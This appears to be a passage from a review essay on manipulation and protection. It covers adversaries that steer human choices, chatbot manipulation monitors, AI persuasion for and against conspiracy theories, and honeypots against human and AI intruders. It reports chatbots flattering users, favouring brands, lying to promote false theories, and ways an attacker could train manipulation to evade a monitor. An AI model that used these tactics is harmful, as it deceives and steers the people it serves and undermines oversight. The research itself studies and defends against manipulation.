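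George and colleagues detected no shift in the fixed points after rewarded choices (p = 0.396), which doesn't support their claim in one version of the work that the adversary reshapes the entire landscape of a person's decisions. In a second version, they claim only that adversaries alter specific parts of it.

The go/no-go results show that a fixed point doesn't directly measure behaviour. The fixed point for the rare shapes rose from −2.81 to +1.32, which, as log odds of pressing the key, would be a rise from 6% to 79%. But people facing the original adversary made only 11.7 errors on average, so even if every error was a wrong press, they pressed for only a third of the 35 rare shapes. The fixed point describes what the network would do if rare shapes kept coming, which they hardly ever did, so it relies heavily on extrapolation.

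For the audit, an investigator would fit a small network to each user's log, calculate the fixed point for an unrewarded choice, and flag users whose value falls outside the natural range. If that range covers 95% of people whom nobody is steering, the audit will flag 5% of the users of an honest service. An auditor would therefore have to look at the total. Among 100,000 users, 5,000 flags would be expected without any steering, but 20,000 would need an explanation. That explanation could still be innocent, because customers also stick with something they like through a few disappointments. The audit also needs a lot of data. Even with a technique that uses information from other participants, the tiny networks needed a few hundred choices per person, and a session with the two squares has only 100.

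George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed points before manipulation predict their susceptibility (r = −0.60), and that 36% of people were resistant. If susceptibility means the change from a person's own baseline, part of this correlation may be automatic. Suppose manipulation leaves everyone at +1. Someone who started at −1 has moved two units, and someone who started at +0.5 only half a unit, so a lower start goes with a larger change, at a slope of exactly −1. The reported slope is −0.86. The baseline might therefore predict how far people will move without predicting who ends up most attached to the target.

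Even so, a regulator could use the prediction to decide whom to protect first, and a company could use it to concentrate on everyone except the resistant 36%. The company could act sooner because it already has the logs.

### Warning people before or during a conversation

A warning system needs access only to the conversation. Warning people about a manipulative technique before they meet it, known as *prebunking*, has been studied for longer outside chatbots. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which prebunking helped people tell reliable content from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In five other studies, however, people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but became better at judging what was true only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

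Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared advance warnings with warnings at the moment of manipulation. They asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies contained scripted manipulation: flattering the user, favouring one brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised, or encouraging something harmful. A separate language model checked every reply.

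Two groups read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand, and one of them also did an exercise in writing a manipulative message. Two other groups saw a cartoon dog bark whenever the checking model found a tactic. One could dismiss the dog's warning, and the other had to type an answer before continuing. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative.

| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative replies flagged | Steered choices that followed the chatbot |
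|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning at the moment, easy to dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning at the moment, typed answer required | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning reduced compliance significantly compared with no help (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests). The briefings came close to significance (p = 0.073 each). Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the warning with a forced pause seemed less effective than the dismissible one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.194). With 30 people per group, the experiment supports using a dismissible warning rather than no help, but it can't rank the four kinds of help.

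The clearest case of harm was a choice between two real hotels. Half the people without help (15) picked the one the chatbot praised, which had a lower rating and a higher price, compared with 13% (four) of those with the dismissible warning. Other steered choices are harder to interpret. The flattering replies complimented the user and then made a suggestion, which people accepted 77% of the time across all groups, but some of those suggestions may have been good.

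The warnings didn't make people better at reporting manipulation. Four in five participants flagged nothing, and afterwards the groups gave similar ratings of how much manipulation there had been. People may have seen no point in flagging a message that had already triggered a warning, but that wouldn't explain the similar ratings.

False alarms were common. In the group with dismissible warnings, the checking model missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulative replies and flagged 4.1 of the 18 harmless ones, so nearly a third of its roughly 13 warnings were false. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the supposedly harmless replies, so few of these alarms can have been justified. An everyday chatbot would probably manipulate less often than this one. If one reply in 28 were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, about seven warnings in eight would be false.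 People might then learn to ignore the warnings or start rejecting good advice. The compliance figures cover only the steered choices, so they don't show whether people also followed good advice less often.

A monitor that changes people's choices without making them report more manipulation could itself manipulate them, for example by warning mainly about recommendations for a competitor's products. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also warn that a monitor has to read every message and could learn who is easiest to steer. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more followed the chatbot slightly more often (r = 0.22). The researchers recommend independent audits of the monitor and want it to run on the user's own device, although their prototype ran on a server.

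### Revealing the tactic and the motive

The dog named a suspected tactic but not the goal behind it. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a display that shows both. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful objective, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. For 238 participants, a notice appeared after the chatbot's third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, small tags marked suspicious replies. Clicking a tag highlighted the relevant phrase, explained how it might be influencing the reader, and named the hidden incentive it might serve.

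People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective on a 100-point scale without the display and 3.3 points with it, or 78% less. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points, so the display probably gave substantial protection.

By contrast, telling people about the bank's financial interest made no difference in the two-fund experiment, possibly because they still couldn't tell which sentences to distrust or which way each was pushing them, as they could with the display. But every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so general suspicion would have worked as well as careful judgement. People with the display did rate the chatbot as less capable, as well as less ethical and reliable. Testing the same display on an honest chatbot, with some false tags, would show how much good advice people reject.

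The display also had access to something no real product would have, the chatbot's plan for which tactic to use, made before each reply. When two researchers identified tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately across 100 replies (κ between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language model's labels barely matched theirs (κ of 0.11 at most). The 78% is therefore closer to an estimate of what perfect detection could achieve.

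Detection worked much better in the Paris experiment, where two human coders reached a κ of 0.78 on whether a reply was manipulative. But the manipulation there was cruder. The chatbot had instructions to describe one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the other in exactly one plain sentence, and the checking model had instructions to look for that imbalance. A company that wanted to avoid detection would be unlikely to make its manipulation so easy to detect.

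Knowing about the manipulation didn't always lead people to resist it. Participants with the display carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of their messages. Their objections to what the chatbot said were about six times as common as their questions about its motives. Those who resisted less tended to shift more towards the chatbot's objective (r = 0.28), although this may be because people who were already hard to persuade argue more.

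Someone who controlled the tags could attach them to honest advice. Smith and colleagues held 12 interviews while designing the display, and nobody rejected a tag outright. Those tags were accurate, but people might accept false ones just as readily. The researchers also worry about a "protective honeypot", a warning system that reassures people so much that they keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they should leave.

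### Teaching people what to look for

Gaziv and colleagues altered photos so that people saw the wrong animal. Gaziv then joined a team that ran the search in the opposite direction. For a picture *x* with a known correct category, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, look for the change δ that maximises

*L*_correct(*x* + δ), with √(Σδᵢ²) no greater than ε

Here *L*_correct is the score that a hard-to-fool network gives to the correct category, and ε limits the total change. When participants saw photos of animals for 17 milliseconds, they named the animal correctly in 75% of the original photos and 84% of those enhanced with ε set at 20. Ordinary corrections to contrast and lighting made no significant difference to accuracy.

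The team then used the network to teach beginners to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or harmless and precancerous colon tissue. The network's score also predicts which pictures people find easy, so training could start with easy, strongly enhanced pictures and gradually get harder. The last two of the eight training blocks included no help, and the final test used random, unaltered pictures.

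| Training | Moths correct | Skin lesions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced pictures, with fading help | 58% | 45% |
| Easy pictures first, not enhanced | 49% | 44% |
| The same easy selection, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Full method | 60% | 47% |

Guessing would score 25% on both tasks. Talbot and colleagues report gains of 33% to 72%, but these are increases in the margin above guessing, so the 72% is the rise from 38% to 47% for skin lesions. Training also took 20% to 23% less time for the same number of pictures. The test came right after training, so the results don't show how long the skill lasts.

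Much of the benefit didn't require altering any pictures, since the full method was not significantly better than showing easy pictures in a shuffled order. This matters for safety because enhancement can distort what people learn. Strong enhancement made harmless moles look like smooth, uniform blobs and hid much of their real variety. Most of the skin images came from people with pale skin, so Talbot and colleagues warn that the method could pass that bias on to learners. Doctors trained this way might be worse at recognising melanoma on darker skin.

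Someone could presumably cause such an error on purpose by exaggerating a misleading feature throughout a training course. The experiment didn't test this, but it showed that lessons from altered pictures carry over to unaltered ones. Every learner followed the same schedule, so the method was open-loop. Talbot and colleagues suggest adapting it to each person's progress, which might make both honest and dishonest teaching more effective.

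### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

In experiments published in 2024, personalised conversations with a chatbot substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) puts the effects at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations and tests why the method works. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons. A language model condensed this into one statement, which they rated from 0 to 100 before and after the AI argued against it in a conversation. The first of two new experiments, with 1,290 people, changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

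| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse than the standard one, although the experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points. The method evidently doesn't have to be covert, unlike most of the manipulation in the earlier experiments.

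At least for this task, the chatbot didn't need to flood people with claims to persuade them. Shorter replies cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and its claims from 26 to 18, with no sign of a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points. Of the people who had the full conversation and began above the midpoint of the belief scale, 23% ended below it.

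The method also works on new theories, though less strongly. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), conversations about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk lowered belief by about seven points compared with an unrelated conversation. A fixed list of information lowered it by only about one point. Together with the success of the single message, this suggests that answering a person's own reasons matters more than a long exchange, although the two studies differed in other ways.

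### The same technique in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that used the technique to argue for or against it. In most versions, the AI was allowed to lie. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

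| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, there was no significant difference in effect between arguing for the theory and arguing against it. Its standard safeguards didn't help, because it agreed to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. With the safeguards removed, people rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger.

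The truth still had some advantages. In the experiment with the unprotected GPT-4o, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people at least 40 points away from it, while arguing for a theory moved only 7% that far towards it. A second conversation that exposed the false claims also lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. The share willing to post in support of their theory fell by 24 percentage points after they talked to an AI that opposed it. The share rose by no more than nine points after they talked to Claude, Gemini or Grok arguing in favour, and none of the increases was statistically significant. For ethical reasons, nobody published anything.

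Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote a theory by about two thirds but barely changed its ability to refute one. Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which it failed to argue for the theory, often arguing against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised belief, because true facts can mislead when they are carefully selected and presented without context. Fact-checking each sentence separately would find little to correct.

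Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations, even when told to promote it and allowed to invent evidence. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that corrects false beliefs and mostly declines to spread them. However, this protects people only from those who try to use that model to spread false beliefs.

People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the AI argued, so the people who are easiest to help may also be the easiest to mislead. Frequent users of AI moved less. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

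### Whether protection keeps up with attack

The conspiracy experiments are the only ones here that test both honest and deceptive persuasion on similar people with the same models and scale. They suggest that the two are about equally effective when the persuader has the person's full attention. But in the experiments, researchers who knew exactly which claims were false corrected them immediately, whereas someone misled by a chatbot at home may never receive a correction.

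With images, attacks have appeared much more effective than help. Gaziv and colleagues' altered pictures made about 90% of answers wrong, while enhancement raised accuracy by nine percentage points. The comparison is unfair because the experiments used different tasks and viewing times, and because people who already name 75% of animals correctly can gain at most 25 points. But this limit applies to many protective uses, since a person who usually judges well can lose more accuracy from interference than they can gain from help.

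The warning experiments don't provide an overall measure of how well warnings protect people. In the Paris experiment, nobody received the same suggestions from an honest chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the 71.7% compliance came from manipulation and what share of that the warning removed. The display by Smith and colleagues removed most of the chatbot's influence, but only with access to the chatbot's plans.

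No one has run the comparison for well-timed rewards. The proposed audit might detect the steering but wouldn't stop it. A simple test would be to tell half the volunteers in the two-squares task that the program hides rewards on the square they aren't choosing, and advise them to keep trying both. If those volunteers still chose the target about 70% of the time, knowing about the weakness would offer little protection.

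A harder test would let the attacker train against the defence. The manipulative chatbots in both warning experiments followed instructions written in advance, and neither had been trained to evade a monitor. An attacker could train against a copy of the warning system, as the original adversary did against the learner model, and keep whatever manipulation the system failed to detect. That copy would be easy to obtain if the checking model were openly available, like the one in the Paris experiment.

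## Exploiting the biases of human intruders to defend networks

People who break into computer networks also make errors of judgement. They work for hours with incomplete information and often rely on rules of thumb, such as opening the file with the most promising name. A defender can plant false or ambiguous information that exploits these habits, so that intruders waste effort or become easier to detect.

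Defenders already use *honeypots*, which are fake machines, files or accounts that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so anyone who touches one looks suspicious. A newer approach matches the bait to a particular bias. For example, an intruder who has spent an hour trying to open a locked file that looks valuable may keep trying because they don't want to have wasted the hour. Psychologists call this the *sunk-cost fallacy*.

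### Why a poor target can look like a good one

*Prospect theory*, a psychological account of how people judge risky choices, offers one way to design bait. Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, use it to calculate how attractive an action looks to an opponent. If a reward *x* has probability *p*, its true average value is the sum of *p* × *x* over all the possible outcomes. The perceived value is the sum of *w*(*p*) × *x*^0.88, where

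*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.6 / (*p*^0.6 + (1 − *p*)^0.6)^(1/0.6)

The function *w* exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. A 10% chance counts as about 19%, and a 90% chance as about 70%. Suppose an intruder can take data worth 1.2 units from one machine for certain, or try another with a 10% chance of yielding 10 units. The second machine is worth 1 unit on average, but its perceived value is 1.43, against 1.17 for the first. A defender could therefore draw intruders away from the first machine by offering a small chance of a large reward on another.

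In Wu and colleagues' example, an action worth 2.5 seems worth 1.86, and one worth 2.3 seems worth 2.07. Their model assumes that people choose actions in proportion to perceived value, so this would change behaviour only slightly, raising the worse action's share of choices from 48% to 53%. They applied the method to police patrols in a simulation of 35 San Francisco intersections but did not test it on people.

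### The ReSCIND programme

Much of the research on people comes from ReSCIND, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme, described in IARPA's *Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defense* (2024), began in late 2023 and was planned to last 45 months. Its manager, Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, told CyberScoop that the goal was to "make the human factor the weakest link in cyberattacks". The programme aims to identify biases that matter in cyberattacks, find ways to induce them, measure the effects, and build defences that adapt automatically.

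*A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (Hitaj, Denker and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from an early test that set puzzles for hackers at conferences in Bangkok and Turin. Participants had to find the vulnerable page of a website. Some saw computer logs that mentioned a harmless page far more often than the vulnerable one. The researchers expected these participants to read too much into the small, unrepresentative sample, but the logs had no detectable effect on which page they tried first.

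The misleading logs may have affected how long people spent on each page. In one of the two Bangkok puzzles, people who saw them spent an average of 31 seconds on harmless pages, compared with 9.5 seconds for the others (p = 0.016). But the comparison included only 16 people, and the p-value is consistent with a test that treated each page visit as a separate observation, which would overstate the evidence. In Turin, people who saw the logs in the same puzzle instead spent less time on the vulnerable page. Hitaj and colleagues describe their results as slightly contradictory.

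### Two days inside a simulated company

Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, tested more kinds of bait over a longer period. Sixty-one people who had passed a skills test each spent two eight-hour days trying to steal data from a simulated small business. Its network had 38 virtual machines, and the only complete route to the most protected data ran through 13 of them. Two groups, of 19 and 22 people, faced planted features called *triggers*, while a control group of 20 attacked the same network without them.

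| Trigger | Intended bias | People who came across it | People who interacted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-protected decoy | Sunk cost | 18 | 10 |
| Altered commands | Sticking to a belief despite contrary evidence; sunk cost | 14 | 8 |
| Fake administrator accounts | Ignoring how often a cue is reliable | 13 | 9 |
| Note offering a quick way in | Loss aversion | 17 | 12 |
| Tempting file names | Favouring what comes easily to mind | 10 | 6 |

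The fake accounts had names ending in "-adm" and belonged to a group that normally has administrator rights, but a settings file had removed those rights. A careful intruder could discover this with one command. The note, written to look as if an earlier intruder had left it, offered login details that were quick to try but risky, and mentioned a slower, more reliable technical attack. The designers hoped intruders would see the slower route as a loss of time.

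### Inferring a bias from an intruder's commands

GAMBiT also included *sensors*, programs that estimate which biases an intruder has. A language model turns the network's security alerts into a timed list of attack techniques, and expert-written rules add details such as whether each attempt succeeded. A second program compares the intruder's actions with models of five biased attackers and updates its estimate for each bias. Its sunk-cost attacker keeps working on a machine as long as

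expected reward ≥ −λ × cost already incurred

With λ = 0, the attacker stops as soon as the expected reward is negative. With λ = 0.5 and 10 units already spent, the attacker carries on until the expected loss exceeds 5 units.

Some of these rules could count sensible behaviour as bias. The score for base-rate neglect rises when an intruder repeats something that worked or drops something that failed, but this strategy, called win-stay, lose-shift, often works well. Another score rises when an intruder targets accounts with names like "admin", although Beltz and colleagues acknowledge that such accounts often have special rights.

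The sensor and the trigger for loss aversion also rest on different assumptions. In the sensor's model, a loss-averse intruder avoids actions that risk detection, but the note was meant to use loss aversion to push people towards a riskier action. The same choice could therefore count as evidence for the bias in one part of the system and against it in the other.

An independent measure of bias could help settle which rules work. According to *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), GAMBiT's participants also filled in psychological questionnaires, and their answers were statistically linked to their attack skill. That link doesn't validate the sensors, because it doesn't show that their readings match the questionnaire results for each person's biases. The experiment also didn't test whether sensing a bias helps a defender choose the right bait, because the triggers stayed the same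 whatever the sensors detected.

### What the triggers changed

Beltz and colleagues ranked progress from 1, the entry point, to 12, the deepest targets. The control group's median progress was greater than either trigger group's, but the evidence for a difference was borderline (p = 0.0495). Most participants never got past rank 2, so the experiment shows little about how triggers affect someone already deep inside a network.

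There is stronger evidence that the triggers diverted effort. In the second trigger group, 49.5% of commands targeted machines on the route to the protected data, compared with 67.8% in the control group (p = 0.003). Security software also raised more alerts about the trigger group on one early machine (p = 0.038). Only the difference in commands would remain significant after a standard correction for these three tests. The second trigger group took part about three months after the control group, so other differences between the sessions may have contributed.

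Not every trigger made intruders easier to detect. Three of the four triggers in the analysis of that machine were associated with 0.35 to 0.99 standard deviations more alerts, but the password-protected decoy was associated with 0.85 standard deviations fewer. Perhaps people can work on a locked item without generating much detectable network activity. The fake accounts did not significantly change how often people used administrator accounts or how soon they first tried to gain higher privileges. The altered command, which closed the intruder's session, did not lead to more attempts to reconnect.

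Even the diversion of commands may not depend on bias. The control network had no planted features, so the trigger groups had more false leads to follow, and these could distract a perfectly careful intruder. A better comparison would give the control group the same number of decoys in the same locations, but not matched to any bias.

### Predicting an attacker's next choice

A defence that learns doesn't need a list of named biases. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* (Veksler, Buchler and colleagues, 2020) used the simple Q-learning rule to predict which type of attack a person would choose next. The model learned from the results each person had experienced, and one version also adjusted the step size α to fit that person. In a game with four attacks and four defences, a random defender would choose the best defence 25% of the time. The version that adjusted α did better than that by only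 about 5 percentage points, and the other version by only about 7.

The researchers suspected that people had noticed and adapted, so in a second experiment the defender followed a fixed plan for 30 rounds before it began predicting. Waiting helped the defender, as it had helped the selfish trustee. Over the last 20 rounds, the model correctly predicted at least 40% of choices for 32 of the 40 people, compared with 10 of 40 when the defender had used its predictions from the start.

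Veksler and colleagues also suggest that some people worked out what the model would predict and did the opposite, as Shannon did with his machine. When the defender used predictions throughout, the model correctly predicted no more than two of the last 20 choices for five of the 40 people. But if all 40 had chosen at random, the model would have done that badly on about four of them, so this is weak evidence that anyone outwitted it.

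### A defence that people found harder to learn

A *bandit algorithm* learns which of several options pays best while still trying the others occasionally. The name comes from slot machines. Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues, in *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*, used one to place honeypots in a game with 304 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants attacked one of five machines or passed. A real machine earned them 10 to 20 points, and a honeypot cost them 5 to 20. The adaptive defender gave each machine a score:

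θ̂ + √(4 ln *n* / *m*)

Here θ̂ is the average reward the defender has earned by protecting that machine, *n* is the round number, and *m* is the number of times the defender has protected that machine. The second term favours machines that the defender has rarely protected. In each round after a short trial period, the defender protected the combination of machines with the highest total score that its budget allowed.

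| Defence | How it placed honeypots | Most an attacker could expect | People's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | On the same two machines every round | 750 | 612 |
| Randomised | According to fixed probabilities | about 447 | 248 |
| Adaptive | According to what had caught attackers before | Depends on the attacker's choices | 173 |

The adaptive defence's advantage over the randomised one has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37 to 113 points, calculated from the published standard deviations. However, a clear advantage appeared only after at least 20 rounds, so the method may offer little protection against an intruder who attacks once.

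The adaptive defender had no model of human psychology. It protected machines where it had caught intruders before, and its changing pattern was hard for them to learn. This is good evidence that adapting to intruders' behaviour works, but not that exploiting a specific bias does.

Gutierrez and colleagues also looked for models that could predict human attackers. One of the two best used *instance-based learning*, which predicts choices from similar past decisions and gives recent ones more weight. But the researchers fitted this model separately for each defence, and its memory decay rate ranged from 0.1 against the adaptive defence to 1.2 against the fixed one. A model fitted to people facing one defence might therefore predict poorly after the defender switches defences, which is another form of covariate shift.

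### How far volunteers resemble real intruders

In another account of the experiment, *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Gutierrez and colleagues argue that ordinary volunteers can stand in for hackers. In the game, every attack on a real machine succeeds, so only the choice of target matters. This design is reasonable for studying how people learn from results, but it leaves out an expert's ability to recognise a fake machine. In GAMBiT, participants with higher scores on the skills test got further into the network.

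Real intruders also risk arrest, which might make them more careful, and a state-backed group can spend months on an attack and consult colleagues. But the bait may not have to stay secret. In the Tularosa study, cited by Hitaj and colleagues, professional security testers attacked a network, and just telling them that there might be deception could affect their progress.

### When the intruder is an AI agent

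IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks* justifies the ReSCIND programme by arguing that the most sophisticated attacks are "primarily human-driven", but that is becoming less certain. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that criminals and spies were using ARTEX, an openly available system of cooperating AI attackers, within about two months of its release in July 2026. Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) reports that cybersecurity agencies in several countries have since issued guidance on such attacks.

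AI agents can show patterns similar to human biases, but for different reasons. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models on document search, not hacking. Putting a misleading document first in the results clearly increased the share of wrong answers in nine models, by 8 to 66 percentage points. Some models were also less likely to change strategy after a record of ten fruitless steps than after an equally long neutral record.

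In people, the sunk-cost effect is linked to personal responsibility for the failed effort. Xiao and Yu found no detectable difference when they described the same failed work as an AI agent's own or someone else's. A trap based on wasted effort might therefore still work on an AI agent, but its designer couldn't rely on the human psychology behind the effect.

Ordinary decoys can distract AI agents too. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them. In the runs with decoys, it spent about 90% of its commands on them. If decoys had no effect, both successes would still fall in the runs without decoys about 6% of the time by chance.

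*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the effect of bait from the effect of fixing the underlying weakness. A small AI model stole records in all 20 sessions when the system leaked a real key, and in none once the defender closed the leak. Replacing the leaked key with a fake one also prevented every theft, and it exposed the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. The bait therefore helped detect the attacker but did not measurably improve prevention over closing the leak.

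Agents may also learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes an AI security tester that correctly identified 97% of openly available honeypots when its instructions listed specific clues, compared with 19% without them. However, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites evidence that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised.

### Innocent users, employees and customers

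Honeypots depend on the assumption that legitimate users have no reason to touch them. In one of Ghifiardi's exploratory tests, a legitimate AI agent already had the correct key but chose the fake one, and the system cut it off. A curious employee might likewise open a file that seems to contain passwords. Even if deceiving an intruder is justified, that doesn't justify treating this employee as one. Ghifiardi recommends short, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block in the experiment.

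The profiles pose a more lasting risk. GAMBiT's main sensor works even on networks without triggers, so an employer could feed it alerts about its own staff. The team also designed sensors for broader traits, such as willingness to take risks and the habit of checking assumptions. A manager could use the results to offer training, but also to decide whom to watch or dismiss. Some of those decisions would be wrong, because the rules can mistake sensible habits for bias.

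Models of employees can also help those employees. In their other experiment, Veksler and colleagues trained a model on the four best performers among 61 people sorting security alerts. They calculated that the other participants would have caught 90% of threats instead of 73% if they had accepted every threat the model highlighted, with false alarms rising from 30% to 34%. A manager could use the same kind of model to find out which threats a particular analyst tends to miss, and so could an attacker who stole it.

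Such profiles could also be used on customers. Online advertising and gaming already exploit psychological weaknesses, and GCN (2023) compares ReSCIND's approach to theirs. A shop would have no use for GAMBiT's rules about administrator accounts, but it could easily use clicks to record whether someone repeats a success or persists after a failure. The adversary in the two-squares task needed little more than this kind of record.

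## How to tell protection from manipulation

A record of how someone reacts to success and failure can help a defender keep an intruder busy with a fake file, or help a shop keep a customer clicking. Both uses seem manipulative if manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning. But philosophers disagree about what that definition requires, and the same program can count as manipulative on one account but not on another.

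### Influence that stays hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. People who don't know about an influence can't resist it or choose to go along with it.

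This fits the two-squares task well, since the players didn't know that a program was timing their rewards.

The account of manipulation as hidden influence does not fit open pressure well. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing from the parent, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. Defenders of the account can reply that a parent who gives in has simply acted on a bad reason. That reply is harder to accept for the experiment with two index funds, where people who knew that the bank had a financial interest were misled as often as people who didn't. Perhaps the chatbot's method was still hidden from them. But then defenders have to specify how much people must know before influence stops being hidden, and hardly anyone knows how a chatbot composes its advice.

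### Influence that corrupts reasoning

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) observes that even people who would never steal from or assault anyone often manipulate their friends and family. Its definition, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. By this definition, a guilt trip is manipulative even when everyone can see it, because it produces more guilt than the situation deserves.

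Nagging is still a problem for the account, since a parent who gives in may have no false belief or misplaced emotion and may just want some quiet. Noggle has since widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. It is less clear that pressure always works by inducing a mistake.

Some definitions of manipulation are hard to apply to learned agents. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes Noggle's account as one that depends on the influencer. In the 1996 version, the manipulator tries to put someone in a state that the manipulator regards as faulty. A program that tries thousands of screen layouts and keeps whichever sells most has no opinion about which beliefs are faulty, so it doesn't fit this definition. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids the problem by treating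 manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows people any reason to do what the influencer wants. The two-squares adversary was indifferent in this sense because its reward counted only target choices.

Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason, and Massimo Renzo's version of this view describes steering best. In his version, the manipulator relies on people's ability to respond to reasons and turns it against them, as happened to players who sensibly stayed with the square that had rewarded them most. Taken literally, the general view excludes nearly everything in the experiments, where people were thinking about their choices. But if any non-rational influence counts, then graphic pictures of the damage from smoking are manipulative too, which seems wrong.

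### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues propose four things to look for when identifying manipulation, including manipulation nobody planned.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. It has *intent* if it behaves as if it had planned how to affect people in order to reach its objective. This doesn't imply that the system is conscious. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On one definition, an action causes *harm* if people would have been better off without it.

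Intent is the hardest of these to measure. One possible test is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The training method for the two-squares task passes this test because, given the same goal, it produced one strategy against Q-learners and another against a model of real people.

A case that Carroll and colleagues raise themselves shows a problem with the four-part account. A program chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. It has an incentive to change what the student believes, it may plan how to do so, and few students know how it picks the next exercise. This tutor therefore manipulates its students unless manipulation requires harm. But adding that requirement would mean that a program that secretly steers people to their own advantage never manipulates anyone.

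Whether an agent harmed someone also depends on what the outcome is compared with. In the investment game, the fair adversary's equal split after an investment of 10 units left people no worse off than if they had kept their money, but 5 units worse off than if the trustee had returned half.

Akbulut and colleagues treat an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds, so they don't have to choose a comparison. This suits testing before release, when testers can measure only the model's behaviour. But we can't use it to tell the tutor from the manipulator, because we would already have to know which influence subverts reasoning.

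Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it often matters more to identify the feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. This seems the most useful approach to learned agents, because a developer can check whether people consented, for example, without first defining manipulation.

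### Nudges and boosts

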